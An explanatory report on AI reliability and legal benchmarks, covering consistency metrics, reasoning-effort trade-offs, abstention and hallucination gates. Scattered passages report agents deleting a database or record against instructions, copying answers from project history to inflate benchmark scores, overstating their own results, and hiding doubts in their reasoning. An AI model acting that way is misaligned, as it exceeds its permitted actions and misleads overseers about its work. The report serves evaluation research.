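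Using only five runs per task also makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent would sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row on a task by luck, so its measured outcome consistency would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.20 instead of zero.

Mistakes in a benchmark can distort the results too. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and is rightly confident looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks. Predictability and safety were better on the sound tasks for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness were not reliably better. A drawback of the smaller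 set is that each task makes up nearly 4% of it. The team also used only one agent framework (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might produce a different profile.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare and averaging would hide them. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. If safety were a quarter of the overall score, that agent would score only 0.0025 lower than if it never caused harm. They instead treat safety as a separate constraint, in effect a minimum that the agent must meet.

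The team cites real incidents as reasons for its work, including one in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

The separate safety score has some of the same weakness. Suppose one agent deletes a customer database in 1% of tasks, and another commits a minor breach in 4%. The first loses 0.01 × 1 and the second loses 0.04 × 0.25, so both score 0.99. The severity scale has no level above "high", so a disaster counts no more than four minor breaches. A buyer would need the two underlying metrics to tell these agents apart. Harm severity, which is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, would be zero for the agent that deletes databases and 0.75 for the other.

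The objection to averaging also applies to the other three dimensions, though with less force. They mostly describe how an agent behaves across all its tasks, so a low score usually reflects a common problem, which is easier to discover than a rare disaster. But a high score can still offset a low one. Consistency, for example, is the average of scores for outcomes, action paths and use of resources. If the erratic agent scored 0.95 on the last two, its consistency would be 0.75 despite its outcome consistency of 0.36. A patchy agent with 0.70 for action paths and 0.56 for use of resources would also score 0.75.

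The overall average makes a weakness look even smaller. If an agent's prompt robustness fell from 1 to 0.7 and nothing else changed, its accuracy would be 30% lower whenever customers used their own words, but its robustness score would fall by 0.1 and its overall reliability by only 0.03.

Rare failures can also have little effect on the scores for these dimensions. Suppose an agent fails whenever a customer writes dates in words, and 5% of the reworded requests contain such dates. If its accuracy on the rest stays the same, its prompt robustness is 0.95, even though it is useless to those customers. Some tests of health answers make rare failures more visible by scoring the worst of several replies.

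Rabanser and colleagues present equal weights as a default and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their work. A brainstorming tool, for example, should not produce the same ideas every time, so high consistency would be a drawback. They also expect the required reliability to depend on whether someone checks the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its suggestions, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

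### Humanity's First Exam

GAIA and τ-bench test agents on fairly complicated tasks. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of whether leading models can reliably answer questions most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 text and image prompts in 20 categories, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer correctly across both repeated runs and the different versions in a family, so one wrong answer fails the whole family. Family pass@4, by contrast, gives credit for what a model can get right within four attempts.

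The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt and reached 100% on family pass@4. They scored 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass^4, with an average of 85.8%. A drop of this size is expected, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be correct would all be correct only about 89% of the time. The gap was much larger for weaker models. Across all 18, family pass@4 exceeded family pass^4 by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so some models that could answer almost every question in the exam could not do so reliably.

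*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas writes that the best model still gets about one easy question in 13 wrong, but one in 13 is actually the share of question families in which Astra did not get everything right. Its rate of wrong answers to single questions was between 2% and 4%.

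This order matches some capability rankings better than others. On ARC Prize's hardest set of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November 2026, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 97.7%. OpenAI was therefore ahead of Google, as on the First Exam. However, thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* noted after Astra's release that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at its maximum setting. At the cheaper extra-high setting, Fable tied with its main rivals at 62. No Claude model was in the top three on the First Exam. The mismatch is only weak evidence of a difference between capability and reliability, because the leaders are so close on capability that small changes in settings can reorder them.

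The way DeepMind chose the questions may also have affected the models' ranking. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of those models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam could contain more questions that Gemini and Claude tend to get wrong than questions that GPT tends to get wrong.

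DeepMind looked for questions that would make a failure seem absurd and left out those that all five models always got right, so the scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Models would probably score higher on a random set of easy questions.

According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the exam over six months. Some of that progress may be an effect of how the questions were selected. Some of the mistakes the five models made in May and June were probably bad luck, so even the same models might do better on a second try.

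Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers concerned visual perception, and that giving a model more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. An office that uses a model only for text can therefore learn more from the results for text categories than from the combined score.

The exam covers only single questions and answers, so it gives no direct evidence about agents. In a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted and often goes beyond the task. This is one writer's judgement, informed by other users' reports, but a question about counting mugs would not reveal this kind of failure.

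### Answers that change from day to day

Someone who asks a chatbot about voting rules usually asks once and can't know whether it would answer differently the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, set out to measure this by asking leading models the same questions every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines a model as consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when people ask in different ways. This definition combines what the Princeton team measured separately as outcome consistency and prompt robustness.

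Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported the first results in October 2026, covering ten weeks, or about 70 daily rounds. In this first phase, fact checkers annotated by hand several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They compared the answers with their own reference answers and judged them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

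Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Other errors were more common, and a consistency test could easily miss them. Several models gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A chatbot that gave a voter in Scotland the English rules every day for ten weeks would pass a consistency test even though every answer was wrong.

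Models also presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. When the right answer changes, a model that repeats its old answer looks more consistent than one that corrects it. Full Fact's separate criterion for timeliness helps distinguish a useful correction from an erratic answer.

Full Fact's design resembles everyday use more than a laboratory test does, because it follows chatbots over weeks in which the facts, and possibly the models, may change. Those changes also make it harder to identify why a chatbot's answers differ. If an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the reason could be chance, a software update or a different source, and the user would need to respond differently to each. Asking again might expose a chance error, but it wouldn't help if the chatbot kept relying on the same outdated page.

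## Trade-offs among speed, cost and reasoning effort

A chatbot's answers can also change with its reasoning setting. Many models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers can often set how much, from none or low effort up to maximum. More reasoning usually takes longer and costs more, since providers charge for the hidden tokens too.

One model name therefore covers several settings that perform differently. Artificial Analysis has separate listings for Gemini 4 Carbon at low and medium effort, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with high effort and without reasoning. The two models that shared the lead on its index in September 2026 both ran at maximum effort, which many users never choose. Claude Fable 5.2's later lead also depended on its maximum setting.

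"High" effort also means different things at different companies. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in their instructions, while Qwen3 cuts reasoning off when it reaches a budget.

### Three measures of delay

Time to first token is the wait before any text appears. Output speed is the number of tokens produced per second once text starts appearing. Time per completed task runs from the request to the finished work, so it includes hidden reasoning and, for agents, every step.

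A model can lead on output speed and still keep its users waiting. In this invented example, both models write answers of 300 tokens and reason at the same speed as they write:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed (tokens a second) | 200 | 60 |
| Hidden reasoning (tokens) | 6,000 | 300 |
| Wait before the answer starts | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time to the finished answer | 31.5 seconds | 10 seconds |

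Model X generates output more than three times as fast but takes three times as long to finish. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has published time, cost and output tokens per task. It first calculated these figures by dividing its index totals by the number of tasks, but later began to weight each test's cost by the test's share of the index, so cost figures from different months may not be comparable.

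Time is harder to measure than cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents based on nine models 21,730 times, on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They recorded delays but didn't rank agents by them. Running so many tests in parallel can trigger providers' request limits, which adds waiting time that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

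### Equal scores at unequal cost

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave costs for three other models besides GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two that tied at the top:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 38 | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 42 | $1.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | $7.63 |

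A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. If we compare only score and cost, Terra is off the frontier because GLM-5.3-Flash has the same score for 18% of the cost. Among these five models, Luna is on the frontier because none of the others is cheaper.

By the scores in the table, Astra should also displace Fable from the frontier, but Artificial Analysis put Fable on it, presumably because Fable's score was slightly higher before rounding. A buyer who chose Fable for its higher score would pay $4.37 more per task for less than one index point. All five of Astra's effort settings were also on the frontier, so each increase in effort raised both the score and the price.

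The frontier moves whenever a company releases a model or changes its prices. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5 and 60 for the older Claude Fable 5, and Opus cost 26% less per task. A model expected to be cheaper can also cost more when run at high effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), Sonnet 5 at maximum effort used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor. Without promotional pricing, it would cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher.

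Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive run was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one of their nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The software around the model also affected cost. On a web navigation test, one combination of model and agent software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

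Their frontier is stricter than the usual one because it allows mixing agents. Suppose one agent succeeds on 40% of tasks at $1 per task and another on 60% at $3. Sending half the tasks to each gives 50% at an average of $2, so an agent that achieves 48% at $2 is not on the frontier, even though neither of the other agents is both cheaper and more successful.

A frontier of score and cost can still include a cheap model that invents answers and exclude a more expensive one that abstains when it lacks an answer. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of web agents, where an agent that abstains scores zero, the same as one that leaks the user's credit card details.

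### Whether more effort improves results

Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort for four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, accuracy was the same or lower with higher effort. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that higher effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs", but the 21 cases may include ties. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than current models can use.

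Results for newer models are more favourable to effort:

- In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, going from low to high effort helped five of ten models, made no clear difference to four and harmed one. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it used up its 20 permitted steps in repetitive loops.
- In *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests whether agents can find security flaws in software, GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 25.0% at low effort to 38.3% at high effort when it received feedback on its attempts. Without feedback, it scored 6.7% at low effort, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high.
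- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to complete series of five tasks. When conditions changed along the way, it finished two series out of 20 at its lowest effort and 18 at its highest, with almost no increase in token cost, because it wasted fewer searches.

Reasoning seems to help most when a task has several steps and the agent can learn from what happens. But a model can fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics, science questions, command-line work and software repair. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on the command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved at high effort, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

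Much of this may be variation between runs. The team ran each agent task only once per setting, and in a smaller experiment with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The extra cost is better established. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on software repair, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the agent called the model about twice as many times.

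Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning as at low effort.

Sun and colleagues also found a reason to distrust some of the gains from high effort. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro, their software repair test, left the correct repair in each project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When the team removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The original score therefore partly reflected copying rather than skill at repairing software.

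Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort, both when they succeeded and when they failed. In one case, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort than at lower effort, but it rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. Kapoor and colleagues had found that agents which verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation doesn't show that checking caused the success, because an agent may find it easier to verify its work on tasks it can already do.

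A company can avoid some of the cost by starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the first attempt fails a check. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. Some of the gain comes from having a second attempt. The method needs a reliable check, which most legal and medical questions lack.

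### Whether reasoning helps a model abstain

If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, a model can't work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why a model must recognise when it can't answer. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including questions that lack essential information, rest on a false premise, concern recent events or have no known answer. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by explaining what is missing, even if it answers part of the question.

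To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on: a version of DeepSeek R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. When abstaining was the right response, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, which made up much of their training, and often invented missing information.

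More reasoning time didn't consistently improve abstention. As the team raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for different effort settings of OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels in 88% of a sample, so small differences may not be meaningful.

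The models often expressed doubt in their hidden reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident final answers. If so, a longer chain of reasoning gives users little protection, because they may never see the doubts expressed in it.

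Tests of newer models mostly agree that extra effort doesn't teach them to abstain, although the effects are smaller:

- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots. In the GPT-5.4 family, higher effort made models less likely to abstain when they should have.
- *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the instructions helped more.
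- *HalluWorld* (2026) counts a hallucination when a model's claim conflicts with a reference description of an artificial world. GPT-5.5's rate was 4.8% both without reasoning and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about cause and effect.

These tests vary the reasoning effort of a model that is already trained, while the 24% figure compares models with different training. The tests therefore support the finding that more reasoning time does not solve the problem, but they are not evidence of how much harm reasoning training does. Training may also offer a solution. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes rewarding models for reasoning efficiently.

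Reasoning appears to help with some other aspects of trustworthiness. Berenstein (2025) reported in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that reasoning models were better at correcting explicit false claims and resisting requests for harmful content. They had no advantage when a question merely assumed something false. Berenstein cautions that other changes in training could explain the improvements. On the MASK honesty test, thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more effort didn't clearly help o3-mini.

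In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents often reported better results than the evaluators measured. One agent did so in 83% of its runs on one objective. The agents' self-reports showed no sign of becoming more accurate as effort rose, so users who pay for maximum effort should still check the results when an agent reports success.

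### Instructions to be brief

Companies can also save time and money by telling a model to keep its answers short. *Phare* (2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, suggests that this can make answers less truthful. It draws its questions from English, French and Spanish sources, including news articles, satirical sites and internet forums, and varies the instructions that accompany them.

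*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) reported results for leading models from eight companies. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of them less factually reliable, and in the worst case resistance to hallucination fell by 20%. Dora's explanation is that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. A model asked about an agreement between France and Italy that never existed can invent a short summary, but a useful correction has to explain what is wrong with the question.

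Berenstein's December 2025 report on the second version of Phare doesn't repeat the comparison of brief and neutral instructions. A later experiment found that brevity can help with a different kind of question. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) limited models to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading comprehension. Large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points, while small models' fell by 3.1.

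Hakim ran this experiment on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models did better on them than large ones, so almost any change of wording might have corrected some of the large models' answers. The models were also older open ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Brevity didn't narrow the gap on BoolQ, which requires reading a passage. The two findings are compatible, since a model can get a simple calculation wrong by writing too much and still need several sentences to reject a false premise. A company that wants short answers should test them on misleading questions as well as ordinary ones.

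### Whether speed belongs in a combined score

The best argument for including speed is that waiting costs users something. Sun and colleagues estimate that cost by adding the value of the user's time to the provider's bill:

total cost = provider's bill + wage × output tokens / (3,600 × tokens a second)

The estimate values waiting time at the average US hourly wage, $33.54. An agent that generates 50,000 tokens at 100 a second takes 500 seconds, which adds about $4.66 to the cost of the task. Waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6 Terra in the settings compared on command-line tasks. A ranking that ignored waiting could therefore recommend a setting with a small bill but a high total cost. The estimate is high for people who do other work while an agent runs, though it also leaves out the time that the agent's tools take.

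Even after putting a price on time, we still have to decide how many errors a faster answer is worth. Suppose more reasoning takes 55 seconds longer and cuts wrong answers from 10% to 6%. At the same wage, the wait costs about 51 cents per question, so preventing one error costs about $13. That is a low price for avoiding a wrong drug dose but a high one for avoiding a mistake about a restaurant's opening hours. A public index that included speed would have to apply the same trade-off between time and errors to both.

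Extra speed also stops being valuable at some point. A dispatcher may need an answer within ten seconds but gain almost nothing if it arrives in two seconds instead of four. In a weighted average, that improvement could still offset more false answers. Artificial Analysis avoids this by publishing speed and cost beside its index, and the website *LLM Benchmarks* has a separate index for each.

Delay can still affect a capability score more defensibly through time limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a component of the Intelligence Index, sets time limits for its tasks. A model fails a task if it runs out of time, but gets no credit for finishing early with a wrong answer.

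## Law: complete work against invented authority

In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Invented citations became the best-known failure of AI in legal work, but Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that harm the client without anyone noticing. Lawyers also need complete work, since a report on 40 contracts is of little use if it misses the one that could stop the deal from closing. The models that do the most complete work sometimes invent more than less thorough models do.

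### What makes a citation safe to rely on

Lawyers call the statute, court decision or other source behind a legal claim its authority. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, set five conditions that authority has to meet. Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to appeal against an eviction order, and a model answers "30 days" and cites a source. In this invented example, each citation fails one of the conditions:

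| The authority must | What the model cites |
|---|---|
| exist | A case that no court ever heard |
| apply in the relevant jurisdiction | A real case from a neighbouring state |
| be current | A real case from before the legislature cut the period to ten days |
| have the status the model gives it | One judge's dissent, presented as the court's ruling |
| support the claim | A real case about eviction notices that never mentions appeals |

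A clerk can catch the first error by searching a database of court records. The other four sources would all turn up in that search, so somebody who knows the surrounding law has to read them. If the real limit is ten days, the tenant misses it whether she relies on the outdated case or the fictitious one.

Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to check every important claim against all five conditions, and to give credit to a system that asks for missing facts, warns the user or abstains. They predict that this would reveal serious failures that tests of accuracy or of whether citations exist can miss. Their own evidence is a small pilot, but an early test by the Australian law firm Allens shows why it helps to mark citations separately. The firm's senior lawyers gave each answer up to five marks for substance and up to three for citations. The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged only 1.60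 out of 3 for citations.

### Legal research tools since 2024

Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent invented citations by having the tool search a legal database before it writes an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a preprint from Stanford and Yale, quotes some of their early claims. Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters spoke of avoiding them, and LexisNexis described its legal citations as "hallucination-free."

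Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial*, the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but still hallucinated on at least one query in six. Their errors included wrong answers and "misgrounded" ones, which the cited source didn't support. A promise of hallucination-free citations could therefore be true in the narrow sense that every cited case existed, even if the tool misled lawyers about what those cases contained.

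These results describe products from 2024, and later independent tests don't show whether the same products have improved. In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI compared three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Vals AI scored whether each answer was substantially correct, supported by its citations and easy to understand, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Legal Tech Monitor reported in *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) that the specialist tools and ChatGPT were both more accurate than the lawyers, and that Counsel Stack did best across all criteria.

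Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. A third large company, vLex, agreed but withdrew before publication, objecting that the test was not designed for enterprise tools. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), its own benchmark, CoCoBench, records what a system cited, where it found the source and whether the source supports the claim. Those are the right things to check, but a company's tests of its own products can't replace a comparison with its competitors.

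### How Harvey LAB-AA scores legal work

Much of a lawyer's work is reading a client's documents and writing something another lawyer can use. Harvey, a legal AI company, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026 to test whether agents can do this. The first version had more than 1,200 tasks and more than 75,000 marking criteria written by experts, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey’s Launch of LAB* (2026). Harvey gives the agent a closed set of documents for each task, such as case files, emails and the law firm's templates.

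Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, five from each of 24 practice areas. One of the public examples asks for a report on a company that is about to be sold. The agent has to read the company's contracts and find the clauses that apply when ownership changes, some of which might let a supplier or landlord end the contract. The agent has no internet access and submits finished files.

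Each task has between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55, and the agent passes or fails each one. Three models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) judge every criterion. A task's score is the share of judges who find that the agent met all the criteria. Version 1.1 adds a gate that sets the score to zero if the work contains any material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

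If two of the three judges pass a contract report on all 55 criteria and the third fails it on one, the task scores two thirds. If the report also mentions a $2 million termination fee that is in none of the contracts, the task scores zero, however good the rest is. Artificial Analysis added this rule because Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a main factor when legal experts chose between two thorough pieces of work.

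Artificial Analysis looks for hallucinations by having a model list every statement that may be false, with quotations as evidence. A second, sceptical pass then upholds or dismisses each item. The check covers statements that contradict the documents, content attributed to documents that don't contain it, and specific claims about the client's affairs with no basis in the record.

The check does not cover citations to cases and statutes. An agent could cite a made-up precedent in a memo and still pass the gate, although it might lose a criterion for it. The gate therefore tests whether an agent invents facts about the client's documents, and would not catch the mistake in *Mata v. Avianca*. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* blurs this distinction by warning lawyers about the damage one invented citation can do, then offering Astra's low hallucination rate on Harvey LAB-AA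 as evidence of progress.

### The order with and without the gate

These are the 11 models in the top 15 entries of Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* in early December 2026, each at its best setting:

| Model | Score with gate | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
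| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 |
| Muse Wonder | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 90.6% | 0.09 |

The leaderboard doesn't show how often a model would have met every criterion on a task without the gate, so the nearest substitute is the share of criteria met. Meta's three Muse models take the top three places on that measure, with Muse Spark 1.3 first. On a task with 55 criteria, Muse Spark misses about two on average and Astra for Law about three. But Muse Spark makes roughly 200 material hallucinations over the 120 tasks, compared with about four for Astra for Law. Muse Spark falls to eighth of the 11 models when the gate is applied.

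Muse Spark accounts for much of the disagreement between the two orders. Their rank correlation is 0.60 with Muse Spark and 0.81 without it, so the gate changes the order of most of these models only moderately. Meeting more criteria is also negatively correlated with hallucinating less, at about -0.45. Some of that correlation probably comes from looking only at the top of the list. Models that did badly on both measures are missing there, which makes the correlation more negative.

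The score of 20.8% also reflects how strict all-or-nothing scoring is. A report that meets 54 of 55 criteria gets no credit, even if the missing item is minor. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes the share of tasks on which a model missed no more than one or two criteria.

Astra for Law is GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal research. According to OpenAI, none of its work that met all the criteria contained a material hallucination, so the gate did not lower its score. OpenAI also advertises that Astra for Law earned full credit nearly 40% more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about 25 tasks compared with 18. Each model attempted every task only once, and with so few successes, chance alone could move either score by six or seven points.

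The choice of checker is a more serious worry. Artificial Analysis tested its three judges for bias towards models from their own companies, found little, and averages their verdicts as a precaution. But the hallucination check relies on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Every OpenAI entry in the top 15 has at most 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and every other company's entry has at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may really hallucinate that much less when working with documents, but they may also make mistakes that a model from the same company tends to overlook. A second checker from another company would help show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

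Vals AI has run its own version of the same benchmark, also on Harvey's 120 private tasks, and describes no hallucination gate. Five models appear in both lists:

| Model | Vals AI, no gate | Artificial Analysis, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% |

The two lists rank the models in almost the same order, but the gaps are very different. Muse Wonder leads GPT-6 Astra by nearly 17 points in one list and by less than two in the other. The three models that often hallucinate score about half as much under Artificial Analysis, while the two that seldom do score slightly more. The models with high hallucination rates meet almost the same share of criteria in both lists (96.1% and 95.5% for Muse Wonder Full, for example), so the gate probably explains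 much of the drop in their scores.

The gate can't explain all the differences between the scores. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* used two older judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave the agents Harvey's own tools. Vals AI warns that the two sets of results are not comparable. OpenAI reports a score of 4.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Harvey's own version. A gate can only lower a score, so the higher 8.6% under Artificial Analysis must come from the other differences.

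### Where legal and general rankings agree

Claude Fable 5.2 led the general Intelligence Index in November at its maximum setting, but at that setting it came 13th among all entries on Harvey LAB-AA. It also cost $39.84 a task, compared with $7.33 for Astra for Law. It would rank only ninth of the 11 models by criteria met, so the gate isn't the main reason for its low place. The two rankings partly agree, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were in the same order on the general index in October as on Harvey LAB-AA.

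Vals AI also publishes a general index. Setting it beside the company's legal results removes one source of confusion, because the same evaluator produced both. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gave these general scores in early October, and the legal scores are from the end of that month:

| Model | Vals Index | Legal work, no gate | Legal rank of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% | 27.1% | 1 |
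| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.0% | 10.4% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 7.1% | 24 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 55.2% | 13.8% | 12 |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.0% | 18.3% | 5 |

The model that led the general index also led in legal work, but the runner-up did worse in legal work than either of the two models at the bottom of the table. The rank correlation is only 0.1, though five models are far too few to show how closely the rankings agree in general. MiMo V2.6 Pro cost $0.22 a task and GPT-6 Astra $25.46, so paying more would not have helped a law firm.

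Which model leads depends on the version of the test. Gemini 4 Argon is not in Artificial Analysis' top 15, so if Artificial Analysis tested it, it scored at most 6.4% with the gate.

Older legal tests barely separate the best models. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* lists the top three as Claude Fable 5 at 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. These rankings fit the results on longer legal work scored without a gate. Argon leads Vals AI's version of the Harvey benchmark, and Fable 5 came first when Artificial Analysis launched its own version in July 2026, before it had a gate. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Fable 5 met every criterion on 14.2% of tasks, nearly twice as many as the next model. A lawyer who ignored hallucinations could reasonably have used the short LegalBench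 tasks to draw up a shortlist.

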